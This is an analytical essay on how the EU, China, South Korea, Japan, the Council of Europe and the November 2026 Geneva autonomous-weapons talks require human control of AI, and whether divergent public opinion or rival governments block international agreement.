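The European Union, China and South Korea have laws that require some human control of civilian AI. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, and in November 2026 governments ended a week of talks in Geneva without agreeing to negotiate one. The civilian laws and the draft texts on autonomous weapons use similar words, such as "oversight" and "control", but they differ a good deal in what a person must be able to do, and when.

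### The European Union's AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them while they are in use. These systems include many medical devices and software that ranks job applicants, assesses welfare claims or estimates whether a prisoner will reoffend. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Whoever uses the system must assign oversight to someone with the training and authority to do it. Foreign companies must also comply if they sell the system in the EU or if people use its output there.

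These duties are compatible with the third level of the Swiss scale, where AI decides and a person can intervene. A radiologist must be able to reject the AI system's diagnosis, but Article 14 doesn't require her to look at every scan. The article is stricter about systems that identify people from a distance, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people have separately confirmed it, although national lawmakers can waive this for police and border officials if they consider the check disproportionate.

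The Act requires the overseer to have the listed abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", so developers, regulators and eventually judges must decide how much is enough. It also exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

Apart from that, EU members have little freedom to differ, because the Act bars them from adding their own restrictions on AI unless it specifically allows them to. Most Romanians favour using AI for parole decisions, for example, but software that predicts reoffending must meet the same oversight standard in Romania as in Germany.

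The Act's requirements were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for most high-risk uses and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, because the technical standards that companies need were late.

An older law, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, limits the fourth level, where AI decides alone. Since 2018, its Article 22 has given people a right not to be subject to a purely automated decision that has legal or similarly serious effects on them. A company can still make such a decision if a contract requires it or the person explicitly consents, but the person can then demand that a human step in. National law can authorise further exceptions, with safeguards.

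A company could try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in 2023, when it ruled that a credit agency's score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it, even though the lender formally issues the refusal. The court didn't say exactly how heavily the lender must rely on the score.

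### Rules in China, South Korea and Japan

China and Japan have no close equivalent of Article 14 of the EU AI Act in force for all high-risk uses. South Korea's new AI law may be one. Otherwise, the three countries' requirements for human control come from privacy laws, professional rules and official guidance.

| Rule | What it requires | Who must follow it |
|---|---|---|
| China: Personal Information Protection Law (2021) | People can refuse a decision with a major effect on them if software alone made it | Companies and public bodies that process personal data |
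| China: rules on online medical care (2022) | AI may not replace the doctor or generate prescriptions automatically | Hospitals and clinics that treat patients online |
| China: Supreme People's Court opinion (2022) | AI may assist judges but may not decide cases for them | Courts |
| South Korea: amended Personal Information Protection Act (2024) | People can refuse a fully automated decision that significantly affects their rights | Companies and most public bodies |
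| South Korea: AI Basic Act (in force since January 2026) | People must supervise "high-impact" AI, for example in healthcare, hiring and lending | Companies that develop or offer such AI |
| Japan: health ministry notice (2018) | A doctor makes the final diagnosis and is responsible for it | Doctors |
| Japan: AI Promotion Act (2025) | No specific human control requirement | Mainly the government, which issues guidance; there are no penalties |

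The Chinese public is open to AI doctors, but China requires online clinics to keep a human doctor in charge, much as Japan does. Chinese courts must also keep a human judge in charge. China could therefore accept an international rule that gives doctors and judges the final decision, with little change to its own rules.

South Korea is less strict about government decisions. Its law on public administration lets an agency fully automate a decision, including with AI, if a statute provides for this and the official would have had no discretion. Software could therefore set a fixed fee, but not judge whether a family's hardship justifies an exception. German law has a very similar rule. Both countries seem to have concluded that human control matters most where a decision requires judgement, rather than where its consequences are most serious.

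The South Korean AI law also doesn't specify how closely people must supervise high-impact AI, so a company might comply by having one employee watch a dashboard. The government said it would not impose fines for at least the first year.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Signatories include the EU, the United Kingdom, the United States and Japan. Signing creates few obligations, and the convention binds only those that ratify it. It takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it.

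The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI requires countries to have "adequate" oversight suited to the context, and to give people whose rights an AI system significantly affects procedural protection and a way to challenge the result. It doesn't require a human to approve or be able to stop any particular AI decision. The official commentary gives human review before or after a decision as one example of procedural protection. A country could choose either, though the choice matters a great deal to someone who could lose her home.

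The convention applies directly to public authorities and to private firms acting for them. For the rest of the private sector, each country can either apply the convention's rules or address the risks by other measures. The convention does not cover national defence, and countries may exempt activities that protect national security. This flexibility probably made it easier for countries with very different legal systems to sign, but two countries could both comply and still give a loan applicant quite different rights.

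### A report on autonomous weapons that all sides accepted

The main talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Countries can choose which of its five protocols to join, each of which covers a type of weapon or its remains. The treaty's members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). The experts could therefore discuss what rules should contain without agreeing that any would be adopted.

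They adopted their report on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of meetings over three years. It covers weapons "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" and causing death "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The legal scholar Aurel Sari argues in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that this definition leaves important questions open. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covered only a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technology. That would have excluded a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. The adopted wording requires only that the parts operate together. Sari thinks it could include many sensors and computers in a military network, and that the parts included might change from one attack to the next.

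The definition also depends on how people choose the targets. The chair explained his understanding of this hours before the experts adopted the report, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. For example, if an officer spots a column of tanks and sends a drone to attack that column, she has chosen a specific group of targets, which on his reading can place the drone outside the definition. If she instead tells it to find and destroy any tanks in the valley, the drone selects which objects to attack and falls within the definition.

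The report requires "control and human judgment" over the weapons it covers, but it is much less clear about what an operator must be able to do than the draft the experts discussed that week. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) listed four parts of that draft's requirement. A responsible chain of command had to oversee the weapon's use. There had to be limits on matters such as the type of target and the area, duration and number of attacks. Only a human could change the target or the mission's limits, and someone had to be able to deactivate the weapon.

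The experts removed some of this before they adopted the report. *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean news magazine Hankyoreh 21, compared the final version with a draft from June. The final version no longer limits how many attacks a weapon may carry out on its own or requires human approval for significant changes to its targets or mission. The experts also dropped a ban on using such weapons where nobody can foresee and limit the effects as the laws of war require. Israel argued that the law demands only a reasonable effort to estimate harm from the information available before an attack. The United States called the ban redundant because another clause already required lawful use. Austria replied that the ban had long been in the text without objection.

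Another deleted clause required the weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Russia, India and Israel said some of these terms were unclear. Turkey said no one could expect absolute predictability from a system that learns, and Pakistan answered that no one was asking for it. 한겨레21 gives the example of software trained to recognise soldiers carrying rifles, which might learn to look for people holding anything long and thin and then attack a civilian with an umbrella. If the weapon keeps no usable record of its inputs and decisions, investigators may be unable to find the mistake, and the army may repeat it.

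Even the order of the words was disputed. The June draft had "human judgement and control", which later became "control and human judgment". In a definition that Pakistan proposed in 2025, judgement means deciding such things as whether a target is lawful and whether the likely civilian deaths are excessive, while control means being able to act on that decision by starting, changing or stopping an attack. Supporters of the original order feared that a machine could exercise control if "human" no longer applied to it. Human Rights Watch had asked for "human" to apply to both words.

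### How much the September report leaves to each state

Several governments accepted the report on the understanding that it would change little for them. Turkey stated for the record that "must" in the text refers only to obligations each state already has. Turkey has not joined the 1977 treaty that requires legal reviews of new weapons, so on its reading the clause on reviews gives it no new duty. It also said that the report's language on control doesn't require constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. These statements work much like reservations to a treaty, though there is no treaty yet.

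Russia went further at a preparatory meeting a week after the report's adoption. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, its delegate called human control important for complying with the laws of war but wanted states to decide its "specific forms and methods". Austria wanted to avoid "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". Both countries supported human control but disagreed about whether anyone outside a country could say that its kind of control was inadequate.

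The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, saw gaps even in the stronger draft. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and for limiting others to objects that are always military, such as tanks and warships. A bus carrying soldiers can be a lawful target, but a weapon that selected it then might strike hours later, when it is carrying schoolchildren. Under the proposal, the weapon could never lawfully attack a bus, so human control would depend less on how alert an operator is.

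### What the review conference decided

The convention's members met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the report. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. By the count of Stop Killer Robots, the campaign behind the Ipsos polls, 98 states supported negotiating binding rules or were open to it, as Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the proposal as it changed:

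| Time | Task proposed for the next talks |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law |
| Later that night | Negotiate an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
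| By 3:30 on Saturday | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were removed. The United States preferred voluntary rules. The final decision gives the experts 2027 and 2028 to write an instrument, and postpones the question of whether it will be binding until they finish.

The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called the result a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. The new mandate goes slightly further than the previous one, since the experts now have to write an instrument and not just elements of one. They still need consensus, and Russia or the United States can still refuse to make it binding. Løvold, who favours binding rules, concludes that states that want them will have to negotiate them elsewhere.

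### Votes in the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly decides by majority vote and no country has a veto, but its resolutions on autonomous weapons aren't binding. They mostly call for reports and more meetings, and they don't specify what an operator must be able to do.

The UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, by 152 votes to 4 with 11 abstentions. The United States voted in favour, Russia and India voted against, and China abstained. A second resolution, which set up consultations in New York, passed in December 2024 by 166 votes to 3 with 15 abstentions. The United States again voted in favour and Russia against. In November 2025, the Assembly's disarmament committee approved a third text by 156 votes to 5 with 8 abstentions, and this time both the United States and Russia voted against.

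States may vote against these resolutions because they object to the forum rather than to human control. India argued in 2023 that the subject belonged in the Geneva talks, and Russia still calls discussion in other forums counterproductive. The American change of position is harder to explain this way, since the United States had supported two earlier resolutions while taking part in the same talks.

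### Nuclear weapons

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed this when they met in Lima in November 2024. Their short statement has no legal force, so it does not bind Biden's successor, and either government could abandon it without telling the other. It also includes no way to check whether either country complies. In *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, Keating (October 2026) still described human control of the nuclear decision as something nearly everyone agrees on.

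The principle is also narrow, because the 2024 statement covers only the decision to launch. Keating recalls Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 received a computer warning of an American missile launch, judged it to be false, and did not alert his superiors. The statement doesn't prevent either country from automating Petrov's job and sending a false warning straight to a president, who would have only a few minutes to decide. The United States, the United Kingdom and France made a broader commitment in 2022, telling a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty that people would control every action critical to "informing and executing" a nuclear decision. That wording would cover Petrov's job, but it too is only a political promise, and China and Russia did not join it.

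### The Paris Call and the UN appeal

Two more initiatives in November 2026 were broader but added little about who must control what. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States and China did not sign. Testing can show whether an AI system makes mistakes without settling whether a person must approve its decisions.

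On 23 November, two days after the Geneva conference ended, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The appeal is not binding, but if governments respond, they will have to decide how far the same requirement should apply in countries whose publics, hospitals and armies differ.

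### Four ways to allow for national differences

Suppose Sweden and Egypt want an agreement on software that reads medical scans. Their publics are near opposite ends of the range in willingness to let AI decide, and the two countries could allow for this difference in four ways.

| Approach | Example of a rule | Effect in Sweden | Effect in Egypt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform rule | A doctor must approve every diagnosis | Little change | Some patients wait longer or get no diagnosis |
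| Common minimum | A person must be able to stop the system | Sweden can still require a doctor's approval | AI can diagnose under supervision |
| Separate rules by domain | Strict rules for weapons and courts, none for medicine | Sweden sets its own medical rule | Egypt sets its own medical rule |
| Mutual recognition | Each accepts software that the other has approved | Clinics can use software approved under Egypt's rule | Clinics can use software approved under either rule |

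A uniform rule is the easiest kind to understand and enforce. A company can build one version of its software, and a patient has the same protection wherever she travels. The AI Act comes close to a uniform rule within the EU, where members share a court and have long followed common rules. Without those conditions, countries that dislike a uniform rule tend to stay out. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines allows no reservations, and more than 160 countries have joined it, but the United States, Russia, China and India never did.

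More countries are likely to join a common minimum, because those that want stricter rules can add their own. But the minimum could fall to whatever the most reluctant government will accept, as it nearly did in Geneva. Negotiators can also hide a low minimum behind an impressive phrase such as "control and human judgment". A vague phrase can become stricter over time, depending largely on who interprets it. A court gave the EU's rule on automated decisions more force than some lenders expected, but under the September report each state interprets "control and human judgment" for itself.

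Governments already have separate rules for different domains, although nobody planned them as a single system. The EU and Council of Europe rules exclude defence, the Geneva talks cover only weapons, and Biden and Xi addressed only nuclear launch. This lets countries agree on one domain without waiting for agreement on the others. It also suits European opinion, which is much more hostile to AI in parole decisions than in traffic management. A strict rule on courts might therefore meet little public opposition, while the same rule on traffic would annoy people needlessly.

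Separate rules for military and civilian AI can leave gaps between them. The ICRC warns that police could acquire autonomous weapons developed for armies and use them outside armed conflict. A treaty limited to armed conflict wouldn't prevent this, and civilian AI laws often exempt security agencies. Separate talks also make it harder for governments to trade a concession on medical AI for one on drones, especially when different diplomats are negotiating in different cities.

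Mutual recognition helps trade the most, because a company needs only one approval. But it requires Swedes to accept products that meet a standard they didn't choose, and it gives companies a reason to seek approval in the most permissive country. It also depends on lasting political goodwill. The EU and Switzerland recognised each other's checks on medical devices for years, until the arrangement lapsed in 2021 amid a wider dispute about their relations. A more cautious version is to recognise another country's testing laboratories but not its rules. The AI Act allows this, so under a suitable agreement a laboratory in Cairo could certify that software meets the EU's requirements.

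For weapons, recognising another country's standard makes little sense, because people under attack can't refuse the attacker's standard of human control. A common minimum with optional protocols seems more practical, since the 1980 convention already lets countries accept some protocols and not others. The minimum could require that a person can always deactivate the weapon, and a stricter protocol could ban weapons that target people. Countries that wanted the ban could join that protocol, but only if every member of the convention, including Russia and the United States, first agreed to create it.

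## The case that divergent publics make agreement harder

On one view, differences in public opinion make it harder to agree on international rules for human control of AI, because governments need at least some tolerance from voters, courts and hospitals to join an agreement and carry it out. If one public wants a doctor to review every diagnosis and another mainly wants faster diagnoses, fewer rules will suit both, and with enough countries negotiating there may be none. This can happen even when governments don't follow opinion polls, as long as some rules would cause them more trouble at home than the agreement is worth to them.

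### Two negotiations at once

Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, called this situation a two-level game. Negotiators bargain with each other over a text, and each of them also has to get it approved at home. A country's win-set is all the agreements its domestic actors would accept in a yes-or-no decision, and a deal is possible only where the win-sets overlap. Approval can be informal, so an army or a medical profession that would refuse to apply a rule can block it as surely as a parliament can.

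Rules on medical AI could range in strictness from 0, where AI may decide alone and no one can intervene, to 10, where only a person may decide. If country A's public would accept any rule from 5 to 9, and country B's any rule from 2 to 6, their negotiators can agree on anything from 5 to 6. But if newspapers in A then report a series of wrong diagnoses by AI, and A's range moves to 7 to 10, no deal is possible, even though nothing has changed in B and neither negotiator has made a mistake.

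| Subject of the rule | A accepts | B accepts | Both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical AI, before the reports | 5 to 9 | 2 to 6 | 5 to 6 |
| Medical AI, after the reports | 7 to 10 | 2 to 6 | Nothing |
| Autonomous weapons | 6 to 10 | 5 to 9 | 6 to 9 |

The same two countries can easily agree on weapons, because both publics dislike the idea of a machine choosing whom to kill. If they insisted on a single level of control for all AI, the dispute over medicine would block the weapons rule too. The British and Chinese publics roughly fit this pattern, with very different views on civilian roles but similar views on weapons.

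For any number of countries, a common rule exists only if:

highest minimum ≤ lowest maximum

A and B can agree at first, because A's minimum of 5 is below B's maximum of 6, but not after A's minimum rises to 7. Whether any rule suits everyone depends only on the highest minimum and the lowest maximum. If country C, which accepts 1 to 4, joins the original medical talks, no rule suits all three countries, even though B could have made a deal with either A or C. Adding a hundred moderate countries wouldn't help. The argument is therefore strongest for talks that need everyone's consent, like those in Geneva, and weaker for a treaty that willing countries can make among themselves.

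A small win-set can help a negotiator. If B's negotiator convinces A that her parliament will reject anything above 5, A has to take 5 or get no deal. Negotiators therefore have a reason to exaggerate how stubborn their publics are, and good surveys are one of the few ways the other side can check.

Existing surveys can't do this very well, though. They ask which level of control people think is best, or whether people would let AI do a job, but they don't ask for the loosest and strictest rules people would tolerate. Someone who would let an AI doctor diagnose her may also be content with a law requiring a human to check the result. Most patients in the Global South wanted physicians to have the final say, so a real country B might well accept a 7.

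In Putnam's opening example, domestic politics helped countries reach a deal. At the Bonn summit of 1978, West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy and the United States agreed to let domestic oil prices rise. Both policies had opponents at home, but each also had supporters inside the government, and pressure from abroad strengthened those supporters. Divisions within a country can therefore make a deal easier. Willingness to let AI decide varies more within countries than between them, so almost any government that wanted to require human control would find many citizens on its side.

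A's voters may also have little reason to care how B's hospitals work. A common minimum of 3 would let A keep its own rule at 8, and few Swedes worry about whether a doctor or an AI reads a scan in Cairo. The argument holds only if B's choice affects A in some way, such as through trade, competition or war. This weakens the argument, because publics are on opposite sides over AI doctors, where a foreign rule matters little to them, and mostly agree about autonomous weapons, where it could matter a great deal.

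Public opinion could still cause an agreement to fail in at least four ways, and the evidence for them is uneven.

| Route to failure | Invented example | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal to ratify | A's parliament rejects a rule at 5 because voters now want at least 7 | By analogy, mainly from research on military force |
| Different meanings of "human control" | A thinks a doctor must read every scan, and B that one must be on call | Direct for opinion and for diplomatic texts, but not for a link between them |
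| Fear of losing an advantage | A's voters expect B to ignore the rule and sell cheaper software | Direct for distrust and for support for weapons, but not for rejection of a treaty |
| Weak enforcement | B signs at 6 and never inspects a hospital | By analogy, mainly from human rights treaties |

### Whether politicians follow the public

Some countries make ratification very hard. In the United States, a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 of the 100 can block it. The Treaty of Versailles failed its final vote in 1920 by 49 to 35, seven votes short of two-thirds. The Panama Canal treaties of 1978 each passed with 68 votes, one more than necessary. Presidents can avoid the Senate by making a less durable political promise instead, as Biden did with Xi on nuclear weapons.

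Few AI agreements have reached a ratification vote, and there is no well-documented case of a legislature rejecting one over its rules on human control. The evidence that public opinion affects ratification therefore comes from other subjects. Much of it is hard to interpret, because a government's policy can match public opinion without following it. Leaders also persuade voters, and both react to the same events.

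For *Public Opinion and Decisions About Military Force in Democracies*, Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo (2020) ran experiments in which they asked members of the Israeli parliament to consider a military crisis and randomly varied what they told them about public opinion. Members were more willing to use force if they had read that the public favoured it, and they expected serious political damage from going against the public. Because this information was assigned at random, politicians' earlier influence on public opinion can't explain the difference.

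The public can also affect policy by choosing who governs. Tomz and colleagues tested this by asking citizens in Israel and the United States to judge imaginary parties or candidates that differed at random in many ways. Security policy influenced their choices about as much as economic or religious policy did, and much more than a candidate's gender, race or experience.

These results show that legislators can respond to opinion on foreign policy, which some scholars had doubted. The results may not apply to AI treaties, however. Voters notice a war, but very few will ever hear whether a treaty requires "control and human judgment" or something firmer, and a legislator who expects no one to notice has little to fear. The experiments also concern elected politicians, while career diplomats and officers do most of the work on treaty texts. Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Soldiers, Pollsters, and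 International Crises*, points out that most research on opinion and foreign policy overlooks such unelected officials.

The American elections of November 2026 give some idea of whether voters notice AI. According to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. Voters also decided on data centres directly in local ballot measures. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (November 2026) reported that they sided against data centres in nearly all of the 41 measures CNBC counted in 10 states.

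Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) judged that AI did not seem to decide many votes outside some local races and the ballot measures. It added that campaign groups backed by the AI industry did poorly while pro-safety groups did well, and that strong federal legislation had become much more likely. So American opinion on AI can pressure politicians, at least over things people see in their own towns, bills and families. But human control of foreign weapons or hospitals wasn't among the main issues, and the new Congress doesn't sit until January 2027, so the elections are only indirect evidence about a treaty.

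Officials in an authoritarian state may still worry about public anger, even though the leader doesn't risk losing a ratification vote. Chen, Pan and Xu tested this in *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness* (2016) by sending requests for help with welfare payments to about 2,100 Chinese county governments. About a third replied. The share rose by 8 to 10 percentage points when the requests included a threat of collective action or of a complaint to higher officials.

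Jessica Chen Weiss found a more calculated government response in *Powerful Patriots* (2014), a study of nationalist protest in China. The Chinese government allowed protests after American bombs hit its embassy in Belgrade in 1999, but prevented them after a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane in 2001. Weiss argues that Chinese leaders permit protests when they want to show foreigners that they can't easily back down, and stop them when they want room to compromise. If she is right, Chinese opinion does constrain foreign policy, but the government has a good deal of control over when it does.

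Neither study concerns AI, but together they suggest that authoritarian governments respond more to the risk of unrest than to public opinion itself. Protests in Shanghai demanding that hospitals let AI diagnose without a doctor seem very unlikely. A relaxed public therefore probably leaves the Chinese government free to accept either a strict rule or a loose one. In terms of the two-level game, this is a wide win-set, which makes agreement easier. Public opinion seems more likely to block a loose rule in a democracy with a worried public than a strict rule in an autocracy with a relaxed one.

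### One phrase, two promises

If no rule satisfies both publics, negotiators can still agree on wording vague enough for both to accept. Suppose A will accept nothing below 7 and B nothing above 5. If the text requires "appropriate human control", A's health minister can tell parliament that a doctor will approve every diagnosis, and B's can say that a doctor will be available by phone. Both parliaments ratify the text, but the disagreement returns when a company from B applies to sell its software in A, or when a patient dies and the two governments have to decide whether anyone broke the rule.

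People seem to interpret the principle of human control differently. In the survey by Jungherr and colleagues, Britons and Italians endorsed it about equally but differed over an autonomous weapon. Governments differ too. In Geneva, Russia and Austria disagreed over who should decide what form the control takes.

This gives the second route better evidence than the first, since both halves of it concern AI, but evidence that one half causes the other is missing. Russia's position may owe more to its army than to its citizens, and no one has shown that a government chose a vague phrase because a clear one would have been unpopular. A vague phrase may also help by getting countries to sign something they would have refused if it had been clear from the start.

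### Whom people trust to regulate AI

Human control adds expense and delay. If A pays radiologists to approve every scan and B doesn't, companies in B can offer hospitals in other countries a lower price. In war, a drone that waits for a person's permission may lose to one that doesn't. Voters in A may accept the expense and delay if they think B accepts them too. If they expect B to cheat, they will see the agreement as a rule that binds only their own side.

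Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* reports how much people in 25 countries trusted each of the three to regulate AI effectively in 2025. Pew repeated the question in only some countries in 2026, and The News International gives the medians for seven middle-income ones.

| Regulator | Trust it, 25 countries (2025) | Do not trust it, 25 countries (2025) | Trust it, seven middle-income countries (2026) |
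|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 53% | 34% | 34% |
| United States | 37% | 48% | 35% |
| China | 27% | 60% | 43% |

The 2025 and 2026 surveys covered different sets of countries, so China's rise from last to first isn't a trend. The 2025 survey included many rich countries, while those that trusted China most in 2026 included Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan and Sri Lanka. CGTN's *China leads US and EU in trust to regulate AI* (2026), from China's state broadcaster, described China as more trusted "among 12 countries and regions" but didn't mention this difference in its summary. In 2025, more people already trusted China than distrusted it in some poorer countries (Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Indonesia).

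Opinion of China may have improved as well. Pew's Moira Fagan told Euronews Next that favourable views of the country had risen over the past year in many middle-income countries. *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S* (Schulman, Silver and colleagues, 2026) found more confidence in Xi than in Donald Trump across some three dozen countries. But *Global survey finds sinking trust in US, Chinese leadership* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that trust in both countries' leadership was falling in a separate survey, and a country can overtake a rival just by losing trust more slowly.

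For an agreement between the United States and China, the medians matter less than what each public thinks of the other government. In Pew's 2025 survey, 13% of Americans trusted China to regulate AI effectively and 76% did not. Pew did not survey China, so it has no matching figure for Chinese trust in the United States. In Japan, a US ally, only 7% of adults trusted China. Fewer than half of Americans trusted even their own government to regulate AI, with 44% trusting it and 47% not.

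People's trust in a country to regulate AI probably depends more on their general feelings about that country than on its AI rules, which few people know. In Turkey, 57% of those with a favourable view of the United States trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12% of those with an unfavourable view. In Australia, 53% of people on the political right trusted the United States, as did 15% of those on the left. An election or a trade war could change this trust even if no AI law changed. People within a country also disagree about which countries to trust, so a government that signed an agreement with Washington or Beijing would annoy some of its voters and please others.

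The European Union is more widely trusted, at least among richer countries. Around seven in ten people in Germany and the Netherlands trusted it, as did majorities in Australia, Canada, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria. That might make European inspectors or laboratories acceptable to countries that would never accept Chinese or American ones. Trust was lower in Latin America, at about a third or less in Mexico, Argentina and Brazil. Only about four in ten people in Italy and Greece trusted the EU, though both countries are members.

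Low trust doesn't rule out an agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union trusted each other very little during the Cold War but still limited their missiles, because each could count the other's silos by satellite. Human control of AI is harder to check. A software update can change overnight whether a drone needs a person to approve each strike. A hospital inspector can see that a doctor signed every report, but not whether she looked at the scans. When compliance is this hard to check, an agreement depends more on trust.

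### Chinese models and American nerves

People may also distrust the AI systems that foreign companies sell. The consultancy Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, not including China, and GZERO Media reported the results. Chen (2026), in *China’s AI outpaces global rivals but trails in trust, survey shows*, reports that people in 11 of the 15 countries put China ahead of the United States in AI. To measure trust, the pollsters subtracted the share who distrust a country's models from the share who trust them. Japan came first with +22, the United States second with +16, and China tenth with −8.

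The Next Web probably overstated the result in *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* when it wrote that "a clear majority" in each of the 11 countries put China ahead, because Chen gives the share in Canada, Britain and France only as at least 40%. It also reported that people trusted models from their own country most, and that more than three-quarters thought it important to keep their data there. A government would therefore find it hard to tell voters that it will accept medical software based on a foreign approval.

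Most people in the poll who said they distrusted American models were using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini anyway. Losing human control over advanced AI was also among the most common worries in the poll, as GZERO Media noted, so publics that distrust each other's models share at least one reason to want a rule.

The American public is the one most likely to fear falling behind. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that in a June survey of 3,488 adults, 36% thought China was more advanced in AI, 12% thought the United States was, 18% thought they were about equal, and a third weren't sure. But in the Public First poll, 51% of Americans put their own country ahead and 24% put China ahead. Pew let people answer that they were unsure or that the two countries were about equal. Those options may account for part of the gap, but they don't easily explain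 why the order reversed. Many Americans probably don't have a firm view of who is winning.

In the Pew Research Center survey, 43% of Americans considered it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, 34% somewhat important, and 22% not too or not at all important. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call it extremely or very important (54% against 34%), and people aged 65 and over were more than twice as likely to do so as those under 30. The difference between the parties may partly reflect what their leaders say. Trump has declared that the country is in a race for "global dominance" in AI, and voters often take their views on unfamiliar subjects from politicians they already support.

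RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports similar answers from 2,000 adults surveyed in spring 2025. 72% rated their concern about China becoming the world leader in AI at 6 or more on a scale from 0 to 10, and 38% chose 10. People who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership, but they were no more worried about China. RAND concludes that the worry comes from rivalry with China in general rather than from fears about AI. If so, better information about AI wouldn't reduce it much.

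People can want their country to lead in AI and still accept limits on it. Neither Pew nor RAND asked whether respondents would support a human control requirement if China also signed it, or if China signed it but might break it. The closest evidence is an experiment by DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel, in which news of foreign weapons programmes made Americans more supportive of autonomous weapons but no less supportive of international limits.

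There is some direct evidence for the fear of losing an advantage, but it is unknown whether that fear would turn voters against a treaty. Researchers could test this with a new experiment that describes the same treaty to everyone but varies whether China has signed, whether inspectors can check compliance, and whether they have caught anyone cheating. Running the experiment in China as well would be harder, since respondents there may not feel free to criticise a treaty their government has signed.

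### Rules that few people want enforced

Ratifying a rule is easier than enforcing it. Someone has to train the supervisors, inspect the hospitals and punish companies that break the rule, and a government is more likely to spend money on this if people complain when it doesn't. In *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), Beth Simmons found that human rights treaties improved governments' behaviour mainly where citizens had both a reason to demand compliance and some means of doing so, such as courts or elections. In stable autocracies, people had the reason but not the means, and the treaties had much less effect.

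A human control requirement might have the opposite problem in some places. Patients in a democratic country with few doctors could sue over an unchecked diagnosis, but many may prefer a quick answer from a machine to a slow one from a person. Nobody would then press the health ministry to enforce the rule. A radiologist required to approve 300 scans a day would approve them without properly checking, and her government could still truthfully report that a human approves every diagnosis.

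No one seems to have compared how well countries with worried and relaxed publics enforce the same rule on AI, so this route rests almost entirely on analogy. The EU's AI Act could provide a test once its requirements for high-risk systems apply, since member states with worried publics and those with relaxed ones will be under the same standard of oversight. Researchers could count inspections, complaints and fines in each country, but would have to allow for differences in the authorities' budgets and general effectiveness.

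Weak enforcement could also increase the fear of losing an advantage. If journalists in A found that hospitals in B were approving scans in two seconds each, A's voters would have a better reason to distrust B than general dislike, and A's government would find it harder to keep accepting the burdens of a rule that B ignored.

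## The case that governments are the main obstacle

All four of these routes to failure start with public opinion at home. On the opposing view, agreements on human control usually fail before most voters have heard of them, because governments that see each other as military rivals won't give up an advantage. Publics may disagree about AI companions and teachers, but a treaty doesn't have to cover those. They largely agree that AI needs rules and that people should stay in control where lives are at stake, so a government that wanted a treaty on human control could probably persuade its voters to accept it. Russia and the United States resisted binding rules on autonomous weapons in Geneva in November 2026, although most Russians and Americans had opposed the weapons in an Ipsos survey.

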